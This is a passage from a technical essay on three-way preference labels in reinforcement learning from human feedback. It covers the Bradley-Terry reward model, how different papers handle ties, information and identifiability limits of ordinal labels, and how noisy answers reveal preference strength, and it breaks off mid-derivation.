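# Left, right or equal: three-way preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what they leave out

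## How three-way labels are collected and turned into a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a frame of a video game or the joint positions of a simulated robot, and chooses an action. A reward function turns what happens into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A simple reward function for such a task often produces behaviour that scores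 well but does not satisfy the people who wrote the function.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences gets its reward function from people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says whether the left is better, the right is better, or they are equal. A program fits a function, usually a neural network, to many such answers. Researchers call this function the reward model, and the agent uses it as the reward in training.

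An answer limited to these three options is a three-way label. It records the direction of a preference (ordinal information) but not its strength (cardinal information). Someone who finds the left clip marginally better presses the same key as someone who finds it enormously better. A graded label, such as a position on a slider, would record both direction and strength. How much this omission matters depends partly on how the training procedure uses each answer.

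### From a clip to a stored label

Christiano and colleagues built the system that most later work copies. It runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and uses the current reward model to improve its policy, a selection routine picks pairs of clips and sends them to a person, and a fitting routine updates the reward model on the person's answers.

Each clip shows a trajectory segment, a short sequence of the agent's observations and actions, $\sigma = ((o_0,a_0),\ldots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1}))$. Segments lasted 25 time steps, or about 1.7 seconds, in the Atari video games and 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, but with longer ones the judging time rose roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest length at which this linear relationship held.

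The selection routine drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had an ensemble of three reward models predict the preferred segment in each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The two segments in a pair usually began in different situations, which makes a comparison harder to interpret because one agent may have started in a better place. Christiano and colleagues told the labelers, who were paid contractors in most of the experiments, to ignore this and judge only the events visible in the clip.

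In an example pair from BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the left clip shows the agent shooting an enemy ship, and the right clip shows an enemy shooting the agent. The contractor, who has read a short guide to the game, presses the left arrow key. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The system then stores a triple $(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the left and right clips and $\mu$ is a distribution over them. An answer of "left" puts all the weight on the first clip, so $\mu=(1,0)$, and "right" gives $(0,1)$. If the contractor thinks the clips look about the same, they press the up arrow for a tie, and the system stores $(0.5,0.5)$.

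The fourth answer, the down arrow, meant "can't tell" and was for clips that the contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate. The system left these pairs out of the database. Unlike a tie, which is a judgement that two segments are about as good as each other, "can't tell" gives no judgement of the pair. According to the guide for the pendulum task, contractors should expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells" in which it had moved off the side of the screen.

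The BeamRider guide also gave contractors a rough scale of outcomes, describing shooting enemy ships as "good" and getting shot as "very bad". The stored triple doesn't record how far apart two clips are on that scale. The label is $(1,0)$ when the left agent shoots a ship and the right agent gets shot, and it is still $(1,0)$ when the left agent shoots two ships and the right agent shoots one.

### From stored labels to a reward model

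To learn from the triples, the fitting routine needs an assumption that links rewards to answers. Let $R_1$ be the total reward that the current model assigns to the left segment, summed over its time steps, and $R_2$ the total for the right one. The difference $d=R_1-R_2$ is the reward gap. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person picks the left segment with probability

$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

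This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. A reward gap of 0 gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in favor of the left segment gives it a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

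The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' rewards. If the segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every time step changes no prediction, so the answers cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on it. The formula is more a convenience than a theory of how people judge. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends it because it leads to a simple training objective, but warns that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

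That objective is the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\big[\mu(1)\ln P+\mu(2)\ln(1-P)\big].$$

For a single pair, the slope of $P$ with respect to the gap is $P(1-P)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-\mu(1)(1-P)+\mu(2)P$. Since the two weights add up to 1, this equals $P-\mu(1)$, the predicted probability of "left" minus the weight that the label puts on "left". Training moves the gap in the opposite direction to the derivative, so a negative value raises the left segment's reward relative to the right's, and a positive value lowers it.

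Suppose that the model already favours the left segment by a gap of 2, so that $P\approx0.88$. The answers then have these effects:

| Answer | Stored $\mu$ | Loss at gap 2 | Gradient at gap 2 | Gradient at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | 0.13 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.13 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Right | (0, 1) | 2.13 | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| Can't tell | not stored | none | none | none |

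A "left" label agrees with the model and changes little. An "equal" label on the same pair pulls the gap back towards zero about three times as hard as the "left" label pushes it outwards. Only "equal" sets a target size for the gap, which is zero. The gradient of a "left" label shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, because $P$ never quite reaches 1. On its own, the label would therefore keep widening the gap for ever. In practice, other labels that pull the other way limit the gap, as does regularisation, a set of techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely.

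The gradient also applies equally to every time step of a segment. When the contractor prefers the left BeamRider clip, the update raises the predicted reward for all 25 steps, including those when nothing happened. The network can learn which moments mattered only by training on many pairs with different contents.

Christiano and colleagues made one correction to the formula, assuming that in 10% of cases the person answers at random, with even odds for each side. The probability of "left" becomes $0.9P+0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one clip is clearly better, whereas the uncorrected Bradley-Terry model predicts that the error rate approaches zero as the gap becomes extreme.

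The correction has a large effect when someone hits the wrong key. Suppose the model favours the left segment by a gap of 10 and the label is "right". Without the correction, the loss is about 10 and the gradient is almost 1, its maximum, so a single slip would change the reward model a lot. With the correction, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is below 0.001, so the label has almost no influence on the fit. The correction changes less for an ordinary pair. At a gap of 2, the three gradients become −0.11 for "left", +0.24 for "equal" and +0.60 for "right".

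### Why comparisons, and what they achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score each one, mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially for the simulated robots and for behaviours that had no established reward. They reported this as their experience and did not quantify it. They also compared the two kinds of feedback in simulation, with mixed results. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) gave much the same reason in *PEBBLE*, a later version of the method that needs fewer labels. They wrote that people find it difficult to score a behaviour reliably and much easier to call one behaviour better or worse than another.

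This argument supports comparing two clips over scoring one, but it applies equally to comparisons with three possible answers and with seven, since "slightly better" and "much better" are also relative judgements.

In experiments on eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to train agents that came close to those trained on the true reward. Labels from people were typically only slightly less useful than labels from a simulated teacher, a program that always picks the segment with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. They did clearly better on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

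On seven Atari games, the researchers collected 5,500 human labels per game, and the results were more uneven. The agents learned a good deal on most games but often scored lower than agents trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so the differences between games should be treated with some caution. Overall, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

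In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips one after another from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of the work, described these as 900 "bits" of feedback. This is a fair approximation, since an answer chosen from three options can carry at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, and less when one option is rare or the answer is predictable.

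A year later, an overlapping team published a direct sequel, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). It described preferences as inefficient because they yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. To address this, the team added recordings of people playing the games but did not change the labels.

### The format before and after 2017

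The practice of asking about pairs of short clips goes back at least to 2012, when Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed showing an expert two short runs that start from the same state. The expert had to choose one, but their model made errors more likely when the runs were harder to tell apart. In their experiments, the expert was a program that compared each run with a target policy. Christiano and colleagues adopted this kind of query, but they dropped the common starting state, added "tie" and "can't tell" as possible answers, and used people as the judges.

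*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes most preference-based methods as closely following the 2017 framework, with additions that reduce the number of labels or improve the training of the policy. The labeller has changed the most. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. The model received two still images and a description of the goal, and returned either the preferred image or a verdict of no discernible difference.

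There is no common practice for handling ties. Ibarz and colleagues trained on them as $(0.5,0.5)$ and discarded incomparable pairs, just as in 2017. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used the same coding in *B-Pref*, a benchmark built on simulated teachers. Their teacher answers "equal" when the true reward gap is below a set threshold, and it skips a pair when both segments earn too little reward. The 2017 contractors pressed "can't tell" when they were confused, whereas this teacher could compare the two clips from their true rewards but skips them because both are bad. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the same procedure, with 0.5 for near-ties.

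Other researchers record ties but don't use them. Wang and colleagues gave the code −1 to pairs that were either incomparable or equally good, and left them out of the reward model's training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, also write −1 for "no preference", and their loss has terms only for the two strict answers. The same is true of *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method that transfers preferences from one robot task to another. In these systems the +0.38 in the table above becomes zero, so a considered answer of "equal" has the same effect on the reward model as no answer.

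*MAPL* (2026), a method for teaching robots to walk, has a language model answer 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means equally preferable. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses the letters A, B and C, and instructs its labelling model to call a tie only when both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion", to keep uninformative ties from accumulating. *PAWS* (2026) stores each pair as a preferred and a rejected segment, so it cannot record a tie.

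The middle answer can also mean different things. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) store it as $(0.5,0.5)$ but describe it as "incomparable". If a labeller cannot judge a pair, this coding trains the model to treat the two segments as equally good, even though the labeller never said they were. The human labellers in *STAIR* (2025) could choose "indistinguishable", which could mean either equally good or impossible to compare. A 0.5 or a −1 in a dataset is therefore hard to interpret without checking both the question the labeller saw and the loss the researchers used.

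Some recent work replaces pairs with longer rankings. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images at once. They argue that pairwise questions suited human labellers, who tire and find long rankings difficult, but that there is less reason to use them when a machine gives the answers. A ranking provides more information about order per question than a pairwise comparison, but it still provides only an order.

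### The objection about strength

In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) described the 2017 input as a fixed choice of left, right or equal, with the values 1, 0 and 0.5. They objected that this choice does not convey how much a person prefers a segment, since the left segment could be better than the right one without being perfect.

They supported the point with notation from the decision theorist David Kreps, who distinguishes strict preference, indifference and weak preference. They argued that the 2017 format covers the first two and omits the third. This argument is unconvincing because in decision theory a weak preference for $x$ over $y$ normally means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$, not that $x$ is slightly better. But the BeamRider example is enough to support the complaint without the notation.

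Cao and colleagues proposed that people enter any number between 0 and 1, such as 0.87, and tested the idea with simulated preferences. They describe the scale inconsistently. In one passage 1 means an absolute preference for the left segment, and in another it stands for the second segment of the pair. Similarly, 0.5 means in one place that the person cannot judge and in another that the segments do not differ.

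Their proposal needs no new loss function, because the stored $\mu$ is already a distribution and the formula works for any such distribution. The restriction to three answers comes from the keys that the contractor can press. A soft label, meaning a training target strictly between 0 and 1, works like the tie. With $\mu=(0.8,0.2)$ the gradient is $P-0.8$, which is zero at a gap of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. A label of 0.8 therefore moves the gap towards that value, whereas a plain "left" would increase it without limit.

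In the Bradley-Terry model, however, 0.8 is a probability, meaning that the person would pick the left segment four times out of five if shown this pair repeatedly. Someone who enters 0.8 on a scale of strength may mean that the left segment is moderately better and be quite certain of it, in which case they would pick it every time. Training on the number unchanged assumes that degree of preference and probability of choice are the same thing.

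## What error-free three-way answers can and cannot reveal: the mathematics

Labels lose some information through human error. To isolate what the format loses, assume a labeller who never errs. They answer "left" when the left segment has the higher true reward, "right" when the right one does, and "equal" when the two rewards are exactly the same. Anything still unknown after unlimited answers from this labeller is due to the questions and the answer options.

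### How much one answer can carry

The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of information. With $n$ possible answers, the limit is $\log_2 n$ bits, so a choice of left or right can carry at most 1 bit and a three-way label at most 1.58. The 21-position slider that Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave their participants in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* can carry up to 4.39 bits. Finding the true reward function among 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, and so at least ten two-way answers, seven three-way answers or three slider readings.

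A three-way answer carries its maximum of 1.58 bits only when all three options are equally likely. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$, the average information is the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. When a labeller answers "equal" 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between left and right, the average is 1.37 bits. If rewards can take any value, exact ties almost never happen, so an error-free labeller's three options convey no more information than two.

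Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, but an unpredictable answer may teach the learner nothing about the reward. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, therefore choose pairs by their information gain. For a pair $Q$, an answer $q$ and unknown reward weights $w$, this is

$$I(w;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big].$$

The term $H(q\mid Q)$ is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function, because the person's answers are partly random. Someone who must choose between two identical clips picks at random, so the gain is $1-1=0$ bits. An error-free labeller's answers have no randomness, so the subtracted term is zero and the gain equals the whole entropy of the predicted answer. The best pair to show this labeller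 therefore divides the remaining candidates most evenly among the answers.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half. The researchers use the example to argue for easier questions, because a real person can't tell the two speeds apart. But the question is ideal for an error-free labeller, whose answer provides a full bit of information. Ten such answers, each halving the range, narrow it to less than one centimetre per second.

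Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally hard, but Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with a finite set of possible questions, choosing the best next question each time gathers 95% as much information as the best sequence if about three times as many questions are allowed. Bıyık's later dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation of the format and proposes choosing the questions well as the remedy. Doing so brings the information in each answer closer to its maximum but does not raise that maximum.

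### Half-spaces and equations

Bits measure how much information an answer conveys, but not what that information is about. The geometry is easiest to see when a segment's reward is a weighted sum of its features, $r=w\cdot\phi$, a common assumption in robotics. In a game where a gem is worth 0.8 and a coin 0.6, the true weights are $(0.8, 0.6)$. The learner can count the gems and coins in each segment but doesn't know what they are worth.

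In one pair, the left clip contains a gem and the right clip a coin. The feature difference is $(1,-1)$ and the reward gap is $0.8-0.6=0.2$. The labeller answers "left", so the learner can conclude that $w_1>w_2$. If we draw the weights as an arrow, with the gem's value on the horizontal axis and the coin's on the vertical, this answer rules out every arrow on or above the 45-degree line. The remaining region is called a half-space. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses the same geometry to learn rankings from fewer, better-chosen comparisons.

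Another pair compares one gem with two coins. The difference is $(1,-2)$, the gap is $-0.4$, and the answer is "right", so $w_1<2w_2$. Every direction between 26.6 and 45 degrees is consistent with both answers, including the true direction of 36.9 degrees.

An exact graded answer gives an equation where a directional one gives an inequality. Suppose that the labeller's slider readings are 0.2 and −0.4, and that each reading is the reward gap divided by some personal scale $\beta$ that the learner doesn't know. Then

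$$w_1-w_2=0.2\beta,\qquad w_1-2w_2=-0.4\beta,$$

and the solution is $w=(0.8\beta,0.6\beta)$. The direction is 36.9 degrees whatever $\beta$ is. A more emphatic user, with readings of 0.4 and −0.8, would lead to the same direction. The length of the arrow stays unknown, but this does no harm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best.

Real sliders move in steps. With steps of 0.1, a reading of 0.2 covers anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the two readings narrow the direction only to between 35.2 and 38.7 degrees. In this small example, three-way answers can match that precision with three more well-chosen pairs, for a total of five directional answers. Five gems against seven coins gives "right", five against six gives "left", and ten against thirteen gives "left", which narrows the range to between 35.5 and 37.6 degrees. Three gems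 against four coins would have been better still, because both clips are worth 2.4 and an error-free "equal" also gives an equation, but the learner would have had to find exactly that pair.

Wilde and colleagues prove a general result (Proposition 1) about an error-free user who answers the same questions on a slider and by choosing a side. The worst estimate compatible with the slider readings is never worse than the worst one compatible with the choices. The proof takes one question at a time. Suppose the user prefers the left path. The choice is compatible with all weights for which the gap is at least zero. A slider reading short of the end is compatible only with weights for which the gap equals a particular non-negative number, and a reading at the end only with those for which it is at least some positive number. Either way, the weights compatible with the slider reading are a subset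 of those compatible with the choice. The same argument covers three-way labels, because an exact slider reading determines which of the three answers the user would have given.

The proposition does not give the size of the advantage, which can be small. Wilde and colleagues measure how well an estimate matches the truth by the cosine of the angle between them. In the gem and coin example, the worst direction consistent with the two choices is 10.3 degrees off, which still gives a cosine of 0.984. The proposition also assumes that people place a slider without error, which has to be tested in experiments.

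A slider also cannot record differences in strength beyond a certain point. In the user model of Wilde and colleagues, the reading reaches 1 or −1 once the reward gap exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest gap that any two available paths could have. With $\alpha=0.7$, a gap of 70% of the maximum and a gap of 100% produce the same reading. This effect, called saturation, turns the equation back into an inequality and removes information about strength for the largest differences, which may be the ones that matter most. If the scale in the example were $\beta=0.3$, the gap of −0.4 would push the slider to its end, and the two readings would leave every direction from 35.5 to 45 degrees possible, about half the range that the plain choices leave. For a user with a very small $\alpha$, almost every reading is at one end or the other, and the slider is little more than a two-way choice.

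Directional answers can close in on the truth much faster when each question depends on the earlier answers. In a closely related problem from signal processing, one-bit compressive sensing, an engineer tries to recover a list of numbers from measurements that keep only a plus or minus sign. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) notes that signs alone can give the direction of the list but never its magnitude. According to *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014), the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to one over the number of measurements if the procedure is fixed, but it can shrink exponentially if each measurement compares a quantity with a threshold that depends on the earlier results. The number of coins set against a gem can serve as such a threshold. Ten times the precision then takes a roughly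 constant number of extra answers, rather than the roughly tenfold increase needed with fixed questions.

### What order alone cannot settle

Enough directional answers can make up for the missing strength in the gem and coin example because clips can contain gems and coins in any proportion. They cannot do so in a task that ends in one of only three outcomes. Suppose one reward function assigns the outcomes values of 10, 9 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 1 and 0. An error-free labeller prefers the top outcome to the middle one and the middle one to the bottom one under both functions, so more labels would not help tell the two functions apart.

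The two reward functions nevertheless lead to opposite actions. Suppose the agent can either have the middle outcome for certain or take an even gamble on the other two, which is worth 5 on average. It should refuse the gamble if the middle outcome is worth 9 and accept it if that outcome is worth 1. Reinforcement learning agents face such choices all the time because the results of their actions are often partly random.

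A reward model fitted to these labels must still assign a reward to the middle outcome. If each pair appears equally often and the regularisation penalises the squares of the rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss is symmetric and the middle outcome's reward is exactly halfway between the other two. The agent is then indifferent to the gamble, which is wrong under both reward functions. If the top and middle outcomes appear together more often than the middle and bottom ones, the middle outcome's reward falls below halfway and the agent gambles; if they appear together less often, it rises above halfway and the agent plays safe. The agent's decision therefore depends on which clips the selection routine happened to show, and the labels don't contain the information needed to correct it.

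*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof of this form. In its example task, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either loses 10 or wins some positive amount, with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case, but the labels are the same in both. The paper connects this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which a ranking of outcomes gives only an ordinal utility function, while choices between gambles also fix the sizes of the differences.

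Knox and colleagues' other proof uses tasks with no randomness. Suppose an agent can end a task immediately by taking a drop with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour, and the labeller sees only one-step clips. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each has a reward of −6. In both cases, the labeller judges the detour steps equal and the drop worse than either, so the labels don't show which route is better. A clip of the whole detour would let the labeller distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed clip length, there is a task with a detour one step too long to fit.

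Even graded labels cannot determine the reward's zero point if the clips being compared are of equal length. The zero point can matter a great deal in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. A penalty of 1 per step makes the agent hurry to the goal, while a bonus of 1 per step makes it stay away for as long as possible. Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length.

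All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge it by regret, meaning how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. They prove that error-free answers based on regret identify the best behaviour. In the gambling task with a win of 11, a labeller who goes by regret calls the lucky and unlucky gambles equal and prefers both to the safe action. With a win of 9, the labeller prefers the safe action to both, so the order now differs between the two cases.

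This escape works only if the labeller already knows which action is best. They have weighed the sizes of the outcomes in their head, and the label records only their conclusion. This may be a reasonable assumption for tasks that people understand well. However, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events visible in the clip, which encourages them to judge outcomes rather than regret.

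### An impossibility theorem for language models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, extended the argument to language models, where a labeller reads a prompt and picks the better of two responses. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm given only such choices, however many, can select the most preferred model for every set of feasible models and every possible preference.

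The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better response to one prompt and model B to the other. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm must select the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. B wins two prompts to one, even though A's single improvement is far larger. An "equal" option would not help, since the two developers could agree on every tie as well.

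A model's value is an average over the prompts users might send, so choosing between models is equivalent to choosing between gambles in which the next prompt is the random event. Whitfill and Slocum rely on this equivalence to derive the form of the developer's utility function.

The proof is short and correct, but how much it implies depends on its assumptions. One is that no feasible model gives the best response to every prompt, so choosing a model means trading off some prompts against others. If such a model existed, order alone would be enough to find it. As evidence that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss fell overall but ended higher than it began on 27% of the prompts. This is suggestive, but a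 loss can also rise because the model fits its training data too closely, which is not a trade-off that better labels could resolve.

The theorem also assumes that labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. A labeller who could choose between fixing the medical error and making the two smaller improvements would settle the example with a single ordinal answer. For robots and video games the restriction often doesn't hold, because the two clips in a pair usually begin in different situations. The theorem also covers every possible preference, including those in which importance follows no pattern, so it rules out a guarantee but does not imply that algorithms trained on ordinal labels usually choose badly. Its proof treats a developer's labels as fixed, so it does not cover strength inferred from how often people disagree with themselves. With unlimited data, Whitfill and Slocum's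 remedy of asking what an improvement is worth in money identifies the best model, provided that money measures value in the way they assume.

Finally, the theorem concerns one person's preference, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. Labels from many people can conflict even if nobody makes an error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this case in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They explain that, with unlimited data and no limits on the reward model, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The proportions in the data measure how many people prefer a response but not how strongly, so the fit favours broad acceptance over intense support. Suppose that three people in five prefer response A by 1 unit and the other two prefer B by 5. The fit ranks A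 first, although the preferences for B total 10 units and those for A total 3.

### Which reward functions give the same order

Counterexamples prove that order is sometimes not enough to determine the reward. A fuller answer would specify which reward functions a given kind of feedback cannot distinguish. Researchers call this ambiguity partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as the existence of several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback.

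Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out these sets of reward functions for many kinds of feedback, assuming unlimited data. They consider the ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the feedback lead to the same best policy, since the learner can then pick any of them. Otherwise, no amount of that kind of feedback is enough to determine the best policy.

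Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues gives two limits on what error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments can reveal. At best, the order of the fragments determines the reward function up to multiplication by a positive number, which is harmless. At worst, it leaves open every change that preserves the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero. Where a task falls between these limits depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues' example of the worst case is weak because only one possible step has a nonzero reward, and changing the size of a single reward is the same as rescaling. The task with three outcomes is a better example because changing 9 to 1 preserves the order and the zero but is not a rescaling.

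They also analysed comparisons of whole runs and of gambles. In the table, "harmless shaping" means adding bonuses for reaching certain states and taking them back when the agent leaves, so that the best policy stays the same. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur.

| What the error-free labeller compares | What stays unknown | Always enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
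| Fragments of any length | The scale and, in some environments, all relative sizes | No |
| Whole runs from the start | The scale, harmless shaping and, in some environments, relative sizes | No |
| Gambles over whole runs | The scale and harmless shaping | Yes |

Their paper left open exactly what stays unknown when whole runs are compared. The result for fragments also relies on comparisons that practice doesn't allow, between fragments of different lengths and even with an empty fragment. Those comparisons fix the zero point, which comparisons between clips of equal length leave undetermined.

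In the row on gambles, the labeller still gives only ordinal answers, but they reveal strength of preference. The labeller chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the top outcome with probability $p$ and the bottom one otherwise. As $p$ rises, a labeller whose rewards are 10, 9 and 0 switches to the gamble at $p=0.9$, and one whose rewards are 10, 1 and 0 switches at $p=0.1$. Seven answers, each halving the range, locate the switching point to within one percentage point. Ordinary clip comparisons therefore hide strength of preference partly because they always compare one definite outcome with another.

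### When more comparisons help and when they cannot

Rewards add up over time, so a labeller who compares different quantities of things also provides information about the relative sizes of their rewards. This is a good reply to the pessimistic results, and the better of the two limits in Theorem 3.10 depends on it. If two coins are exactly as good as one gem, a gem's reward is twice a coin's. In Skalse and colleagues' example, one action earns as much in a single step as another earns in two. The tie between them fixes the ratio of their rewards, and only rescaling the rewards preserves it. Without an exact tie, comparing $k$ gems with $m$ coins still establishes whether the ratio of a gem's reward to a coin's is above or below $m/k$.

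The same method would settle the question about the even gamble if an outcome could occur more than once in a clip. One clip would show the middle outcome twice, and the other would show the top and bottom outcomes once each. Their totals would be 18 and 10 under the rewards 10, 9 and 0, but 2 and 10 under the rewards 10, 1 and 0, so the labels would differ. The labeller would in effect be choosing between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the other two, with both expected rewards doubled.

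In such cases, leaving out the strength of a preference only slows learning. Several directional answers can together establish what a graded label would convey in one, and the delay is short if the learner chooses its questions well. Recovering strength this way requires an environment that produces the necessary combinations, clips long enough to contain them, and a labeller who adds rewards up. Someone who cares less about the tenth coin than the first will give answers that imply the wrong ratio, even if each answer accurately reports their preference.

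Collecting more three-way labels cannot settle which policy is best when no permitted comparison distinguishes between two reward functions that have different optimal policies. This happens if the task ends after a single outcome, if a trade-off unfolds over more steps than a clip contains, or if labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. The researcher then has to change the answer options or the question. If all the reward functions consistent with the labels have the same optimal policy, knowing the strength of the preferences would not change the policy. For example, in a task with no randomness where the labeller compares complete runs from the same start, the order of the runs already identifies the best one.

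BeamRider probably lies in between. Its rewards accumulate, so in theory comparisons could show how many enemy ships are worth one hit on the player. The labeller would need to compare a clip in which the agent shoots several ships and gets hit with one in which neither happens. A 1.7-second clip has little room for that many events, and longer clips would take people longer to judge.

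## How strength can be recovered from many noisy answers

The rewards 10, 9 and 0 and the rewards 10, 1 and 0 lead to identical labels only if the labeller never errs. If the labeller errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they pick the top outcome over the middle one about 73% of the time under the first set, where the two rewards differ by 1, and more than 99.9% of the time under the second, where they differ by 9. Twenty answers to this one pair would usually be enough to distinguish the two sets of rewards, because at 73% the chance of picking the top outcome twenty times in a row is only 0.2%.

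If people make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, the rate of mistakes across many answers measures how close they are. This is the main reply to the objection that directional labels lose the strength of a preference. The impossibility theorem for language models does not rule out recovering strength this way.

People seem to make more mistakes on close pairs. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known. The pooled choices follow a logistic curve, with about 76% correct when the bars differ by one step and 97% when they differ by three.

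The evidence on preferences is thinner. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own queries and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 pairs (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern between people in HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons between language-model responses. Across 57,566 votes, the strength some annotators stated correlated at about 0.30 with whether another annotator chose the same side.

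### From frequencies to gaps

If a labeller picks the left clip with probability $P$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward gap as

$$d=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A frequency of 95% corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 and 99% to about 4.6, a difference of 1.7, whereas going from 50% to 54% adds only 0.16 to the gap. A small error in a high frequency therefore causes a large error in the gap.

To find out how large, let $y$ be 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". When the gap changes slightly, the log-probability of the observed answer changes at the rate $y-P$. This rate averages zero at the true gap, and its variance is $P(1-P)$. Statisticians call this variance the Fisher information, and it measures how much one answer narrows down the gap. For $n$ independent answers to the same pair the information is $nP(1-P)$, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

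$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}.$$

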